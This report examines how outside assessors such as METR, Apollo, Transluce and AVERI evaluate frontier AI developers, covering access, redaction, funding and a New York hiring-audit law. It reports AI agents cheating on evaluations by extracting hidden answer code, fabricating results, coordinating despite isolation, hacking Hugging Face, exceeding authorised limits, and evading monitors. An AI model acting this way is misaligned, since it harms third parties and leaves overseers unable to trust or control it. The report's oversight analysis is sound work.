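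Anthropic redacted five passages. METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR accepted that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little from them, but thought that part of one could be published with little harm. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

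METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but disputed some of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. The original answers were already in Anthropic's system card, so METR's contribution was to explain why they mattered.

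Neither review could have determined whether a model was released, because customers were already using Opus 4 and 4.1, and Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks. METR counted those weeks without a major incident as evidence and wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion. The reviews changed what Anthropic claimed about its models and prompted some further investigation. METR also recommended practical changes, including that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. Whether Anthropic follows such recommendations would be a better test of influence than the number of objections METR withdraws.

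### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

OpenAI gave METR much more access and information for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than it had for GPT-4, but METR's measurement of the model still failed. METR received the final model, a version without safety restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to running it with OpenAI's own software (METR, 2026). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk.

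METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

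| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If OpenAI had promised to delay any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, it could have released this one under METR's usual method but not under the other two. Deeper access could not solve this problem, because the tasks let the model cheat.

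METR still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on OpenAI's own results from other benchmarks, which the company had shared.

OpenAI released the model to selected partners on 26 June, the day METR published its findings, according to R&D World. OpenAI's system card also reported cheating, and fabricated research results. METR had seen incidents that OpenAI found through its own monitoring, and was reassured by the company's openness about them. The evaluation therefore supported something OpenAI already knew, and METR does not connect the evaluation to any change in the release.

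METR had far better access than it had with GPT-4 three years earlier, but hardly any more authority. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

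### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what the agents had done, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

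METR took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It could afford to work without a fee because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months.

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

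They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

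Wijk and colleagues record one direct use of their work, which partly informed OpenAI's own report on the incident. They did not see that report before publication. OpenAI's other measures are harder to credit to them, because the company was already running its own investigation and planning repairs. It had also deactivated and locked away the research model apparently behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, after the investigators' first visit, but they do not say whether their early findings influenced the talk.

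OpenAI also limited what the investigators could influence. It chose the dates they examined and excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned repairs. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could address it. The investigators could therefore tell OpenAI what its agents had done, but recommending a remedy was not their job. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted broader access for such work, including running all the models involved and searching the training data for similar incidents.

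OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. Wijk and colleagues also edited the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In contrast, METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

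*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes a pressure that Brundage and colleagues had only suspected. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. They wanted developers to offer the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get, or lawmakers to consider requiring it after serious incidents.

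### AVERI's double-blind test of Gemini

An outsider who tests a closed model usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers. The developer could then train its next model on them, even by accident, and the questions would no longer measure anything. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The outsider could keep the questions private by running the model on its own computers, but that requires the model's weights, which developers guard closely. Trask and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had shared its weights to protect a benchmark.

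In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Google announced a test that avoided both risks. AVERI is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that plans trial audits but does not aim to become an auditor. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished questions from a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. AVERI took no payment, according to MINT Research.

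The method uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. It works as follows:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special control.
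3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed "fingerprint" of the software it is running. Any change to the software produces a different fingerprint, so both can check that the enclave is running what they agreed to.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model and questions, so that each can write code that will work with the real ones.
5. They upload the real model, questions and code in encrypted form. Each may black out parts of its code to protect trade secrets.
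6. Each examines the rest of the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both parties approve.
7. The enclave puts the questions to the model and sends the results to the evaluator. It then shuts down.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial of the same software by Anthropic and the British institute. They used an old public model and public questions, so neither risked revealing secrets. The Gemini test protected real secrets, but less completely than the design intended. MINT Research reports that some of Google's code was too hard to adapt, and that AVERI agreed to run it without being able to inspect all of it.

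The enclave was also on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and checked the fingerprints. Trask and colleagues say such a system is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against its users. Because AVERI was testing a Google model, the result would have been more convincing if the enclave had been on a rival's cloud.

Double-blind evaluation removes one reason for a developer to refuse an outside test, the risk of losing its model weights, and lets the evaluator keep its questions private. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say this matters most for sensitive tests, such as tests for hacking or tests run by government bodies. A good score is also more credible when the developer could not have trained on the questions, which gives the developer a commercial reason to take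 part.

But keeping the test questions secret may make it harder for a developer to act on a bad score. Developers have found real faults in benchmarks by examining the questions their models failed. A developer that cannot see the questions cannot do this, and it also learns less about what to fix in its model. AVERI partly addressed this by giving Google a confidential report with some numbers and a description of its findings. Neither AVERI nor Google published a safety score, and there is no public record of Google changing anything in response. Google had released the model more than a year earlier, so the result could not affect its launch.

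### A release stopped by internal tests

The clearest example of a test result stopping a release comes from a company's own tests. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

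This reached the fifth step of adoption, deciding an action, which no outside assessment in these accounts is known to have done. Several things could explain the difference. OpenAI's staff could test the model before the company committed to a launch, while METR reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 after it was public. OpenAI's staff also knew how the tests worked and could repeat them. And people tend to give more weight to their own answers than to an adviser's, as the experiments on advice found.

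One internal case can't show which explanation is right or rule out that outsiders influenced it. After the Hugging Face attack and the reports on it, OpenAI's managers may have taken a model that exceeded its limits more seriously than they would have a year earlier, which would be conceptual use.

### The cases that companies allow

When AVERI launched, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) noted that developers were not required to conduct outside evaluations or report them in a standard way. Most of what the public knows about these evaluations therefore depends on what developers permitted.

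| Case | Control over publication | Effect that outsiders can trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | METR had no right to disclose its findings | OpenAI described the work in its system card |
| Anthropic's risk report, 2025 | Anthropic reviewed METR's text and changed nothing | Anthropic corrected a claim about training and revised its report |
| Anthropic's risk report, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto the whole review | Anthropic revised its report |
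| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve METR's text | None reported |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI drew on the findings in its own report |
| Gemini, August 2026 | AVERI's report to Google is confidential | None reported |

A veto over publication can distort the record even if a company uses it rarely. Suppose outsiders complete 20 reviews, half of them favourable. If developers allow all ten favourable reviews and block six of the others, the public sees 14 reviews, 71% of them favourable, and gets the wrong impression even if every assessor was honest.

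In 2026, Anthropic let METR disclose its review of the company's risk report while the work was still going on, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact secrets but not veto a whole review.

This does not help with developers that never invite outsiders. Every review or test of a particular developer on METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 concerns Anthropic or OpenAI, including the later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the work behind both companies' agreements with outside assessors that autumn. If these two companies are unusually willing to change, outsiders would achieve less at a developer that a law had forced to admit them. But they might also find more mistakes there, since a company that has never let outsiders in has had less help finding its mistakes and may have kept them out because it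 expected them to find some.

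## Assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outside assessors work inside the companies, sometimes for months. They use company computers and have access to some internal systems and staff. Some can examine a model while it is still in training, which testers who receive a finished model cannot do. A company can still ignore what these assessors find, so the agreements are not evidence of adoption.

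### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised "employee-like access", and critics later held the phrase against him.

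The attack on Hugging Face had put both companies under pressure. It contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings about AI caught lawmakers' attention. Later in September, both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described how embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

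Publication was harder to agree on. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run would interest a competitor, but also helps an assessor judge how fast the company's models are improving. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

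### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The last exclusion could matter for safety, because a model's architecture can affect whether people can read its reasoning.

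Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic has urged its staff to share information with METR's six evaluators, and that a barrier separates the evaluators from their METR colleagues.

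Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

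SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Waiting to expand them may be sensible caution with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to offend Anthropic in a review that Anthropic has to approve.

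### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Each has its own subject and its own terms.

Apollo has the broadest question, which is whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

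1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo's access includes relevant code and data, records of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the ability to question versions of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if it is technically infeasible to provide, creates a security risk or contains intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

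METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system during the summer and has a preliminary agreement to assess the system again.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. The pilot will run for six weeks from early December 2026. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected evaluations, many transcripts and documents in which OpenAI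 argues that its models are safe.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire is probably the least able of the four to provide an independent verdict, but OpenAI may be more likely to adopt Goodfire's findings than the other assessors', because the people who receive them will be looking for ways to fix the model.

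| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Different for each assessor; limited to agreed models and subjects |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information; detailed rules not reported | Apollo may speak to approved employees and ask for others; METR's and Goodfire's rules not reported |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
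| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR can question it in public | Can cover confidential evidence; Apollo and Transluce can say how it affected their conclusions |
| Money | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; Apollo's and Goodfire's terms not reported |
| Duration | Not reported | Apollo, four months; Transluce, six weeks; METR and Goodfire not reported |

OpenAI's terms on disclosing redactions have become more open since the summer. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions after testing its monitoring system, but expected more transparency in future. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions.

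### Approved contacts and attestation

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a concern that managers don't share therefore cannot raise it with Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI has already chosen that employee to talk to Apollo.

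Apollo also cannot freely publish what approved employees tell it. It needs either independent evidence or an attestation, a formal statement in which OpenAI confirms something Apollo learned informally. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If the records are outside its scope, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's remark.

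This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken about things they mention in passing, and an attestation makes the company responsible for the claim. But readers won't know whether OpenAI declined to attest because the claim was false, secret or embarrassing. OpenAI also learns from a request for an attestation that somebody has been talking about the subject, and if the list of approved contacts is short, managers may be able to guess who.

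METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff. Employees may not talk even when they have permission, as METR found when it got only one interview for its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, while OpenAI was still negotiating with its assessors, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

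Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

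Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups would now fear being next.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information. They also said the breach of trust went beyond anything the three had described in their open letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

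Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and Korbak says he does not know what he is supposed to have told METR. Both sides agree that sensitive information was at issue, but disagree on whether the researchers mishandled it and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, whichever side is right. A list of approved contacts might reassure some of them, since anyone on it would know that the company permits the conversation. But permission may not be enough, because Korbak had also believed that talking to METR was part of his job.

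The former employees feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR the following month. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is only slightly too strong, because METR and Redwood revealed much about the Hugging Face attack, within the limits OpenAI set.

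### Redactions and disputes

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It shows how much a company can remove from an assessment without changing the conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff a little over 11 weeks. METR drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

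METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was able to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

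Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster, and so increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence if it would help competitors, but a company that simply wanted to protect its commercial lead would say the same thing.

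In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that such evidence should be published. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the study of how people might lose control of AI is too new for the public to rely on assessors' private judgement. Like Brundage and colleagues, she finds companies' claims hard to verify, and she adds that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. By contrast, when an engineer in Gujarat measured a chimney's emissions, a reader needed to know only that the measurement was honest.

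METR's report supports her argument, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if METR was completely honest and careful, an outside researcher with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

The study began before Anthropic's new programme, and McCandlish describes it as separate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, whereas the October terms allow only narrowly defined redactions. Even these can cover a lot, since almost anything about how Anthropic trains its models might help a competitor. The first reports from the embedded METR team should show how much difference the new wording makes.

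At least one of OpenAI's assessors, Transluce, has a route for disputes about access or redactions. It first raises them with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and will give it the unredacted findings.

The committee will therefore read results on internal-only models, which the public will not see. This is useful if its members press executives to act on the results. But every stage of the dispute process takes place within OpenAI or the foundation's board, so Transluce's main outside leverage is publicity. Transluce plans to report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

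### Who pays, and other conflicts of interest

METR takes no payment for any risk assessment, but developers give it free access and credits, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If it fell out with a developer, it could lose that support as well as the assignment. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

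Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with Accenture, which it pays directly, is in tension with that principle. Tom's Guide reports that the two have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but some of its managers have a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

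Anthropic agrees that paying its own evaluator is not ideal, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Until such funding exists, only organisations that can raise money elsewhere can realistically refuse payment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, more than ten times the commitments METR had recently raised.

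Goodfire has a different possible conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. But if a future sale is possible, its owners have a financial interest in staying on good terms with the company whose models it is examining.

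Developers also worry about assessors' other loyalties. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has reason to fear its secrets could reach the other. The barrier between METR's team at Anthropic and the rest of METR reduces that danger, but it probably makes it harder for colleagues to check the team's reasoning or compare the two companies.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes a person wait a set time before moving between jobs that might conflict, such as assessing one developer and working for its competitor. Transluce's published terms do not mention a cooling-off period, but they let OpenAI reject individual staff over conflicts, security or confidentiality. Such rejections can keep out someone who is about to join a competitor, or an assessor whom OpenAI finds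 too critical, though nobody has reported the latter.

### Whether OpenAI met Altman's pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce negotiated the terms and has an interest in good relations with OpenAI, so its statement is strong evidence that at least one of the four agreements falls short of what Altman promised.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a broader criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor who could read them might find a problem that nobody thought to mention in an interview. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors,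 but also thinks the agreements do not meet the pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

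She has a fair point about the programme's usefulness, because Apollo does not need the whole company's messages to test whether a training run rewarded deception. But this does not resolve the complaint about the pledge, because an assessor with a fixed scope, unlike an employee, has to ask permission before following a problem from one team to another. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

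### How much six people can examine

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that even Anthropic's more generous terms are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replies that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

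METR's study of AI research at Anthropic gives a rough idea of what such a team could do. It took about 27 weeks of one person's time to answer one main question, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, six people working full time could finish about ten similar studies a year. Those studies would add substantially to public knowledge but leave most of the company unexamined.

Small teams are better at measuring common problems than at ruling out rare ones. If one in 1,000 records shows an agent evading its monitor, a team that reads 500 records at random has a 39% chance of finding at least one case, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. This makes Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, especially hard to verify, because a single overlooked case would make it false.

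Assessors can use AI to read more, but they then face the same risk of error or deception that METR and Redwood faced in the Hugging Face investigation. They can also search for suspicious records instead of sampling at random, though a search finds only the kinds of trouble someone thought to look for.

### Closer evidence and greater dependence

Internal access can change what an assessor concludes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump, with no change in the underlying pace. METR could see the scores of unreleased models, which make that explanation much harder to defend. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

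Working inside may also help staff adopt findings. An assessor can show an engineer the record behind a result, hear any objection and repeat the test the same day. METR can examine OpenAI's training run before the company has committed to releasing the resulting model, so a bad result is more likely to change a decision. The experiments on advice also suggest that outsiders have more influence when people hear from them early.

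The drawback of embedding assessors is that they need the host's continuing cooperation. The host chooses the assessor, approves requests for data and decides whether to renew the agreement. OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more truthful after plants lost the power to choose and pay them. METR and Transluce refuse the host's money, but they still depend on the host for selection, data and renewal.

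METR has nevertheless publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading METR's work and Anthropic's safety framework, and said it looked as if Anthropic had crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

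McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its framework, along with new safety and security measures. His reply counts as acknowledgement, the second step of adoption. Because he shared many of METR's conclusions, Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the new measures.

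## Legal duties and regulators' own use of outside assessments

A company that invites assessors can choose them, limit what they see and stop inviting them. A law can take away some of those choices, but it might not require the company to act on the assessment, and the regulator can ignore it too. New York City's law on hiring software is a useful first example because researchers and government auditors have both checked how it works in practice.

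### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies people seeking a job or promotion. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists three main duties for employers that use such software. They must hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the software. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

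The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation but does not prove discrimination.

Local Law 144 only requires employers to report the ratios, as Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance*. It does not stop them from using software that fails this test. The city does not punish a bad result, but a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use it as evidence of discrimination. An employer may therefore prefer not to know the result, much like an AI developer whose test results could be used against it in court. Wright and colleagues put the maximum total fines for a year of non-compliance at $547,500,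 but a discrimination case could cost the employer far more.

Employers also have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could rent the same program, and only one would need an audit if the other said it gave more weight to interviews.

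Most employers rent the software from a vendor, but the law puts the duties on the employer. An auditor hired by the employer often cannot see the vendor's training data or how the program works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Why silence proved nothing

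Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
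| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of these employers without a published audit have not necessarily broken the law. An employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the rules, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

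They wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The other said it complied by not using its hiring software for jobs in New York City, though it used the software elsewhere. That employer changed its practice because of the law, without any findings from an auditor.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the students began their search.

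Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, since the one employer that removed its report may have stopped using the software. But the pattern fits Dye's theory of disclosure, in which outsiders may be unable to tell a company withholding bad news from one with no news. Hiding bad results would have been harder if New York had required every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software, and what for.

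The study has important limits. It took place only a few months after the law came into force, when auditors were still new to the work. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so they may not represent employers of less qualified workers. The study also did not measure discrimination before and after the law, so it cannot show whether any employer's hiring became fairer.

### The audit of the enforcing agency

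New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

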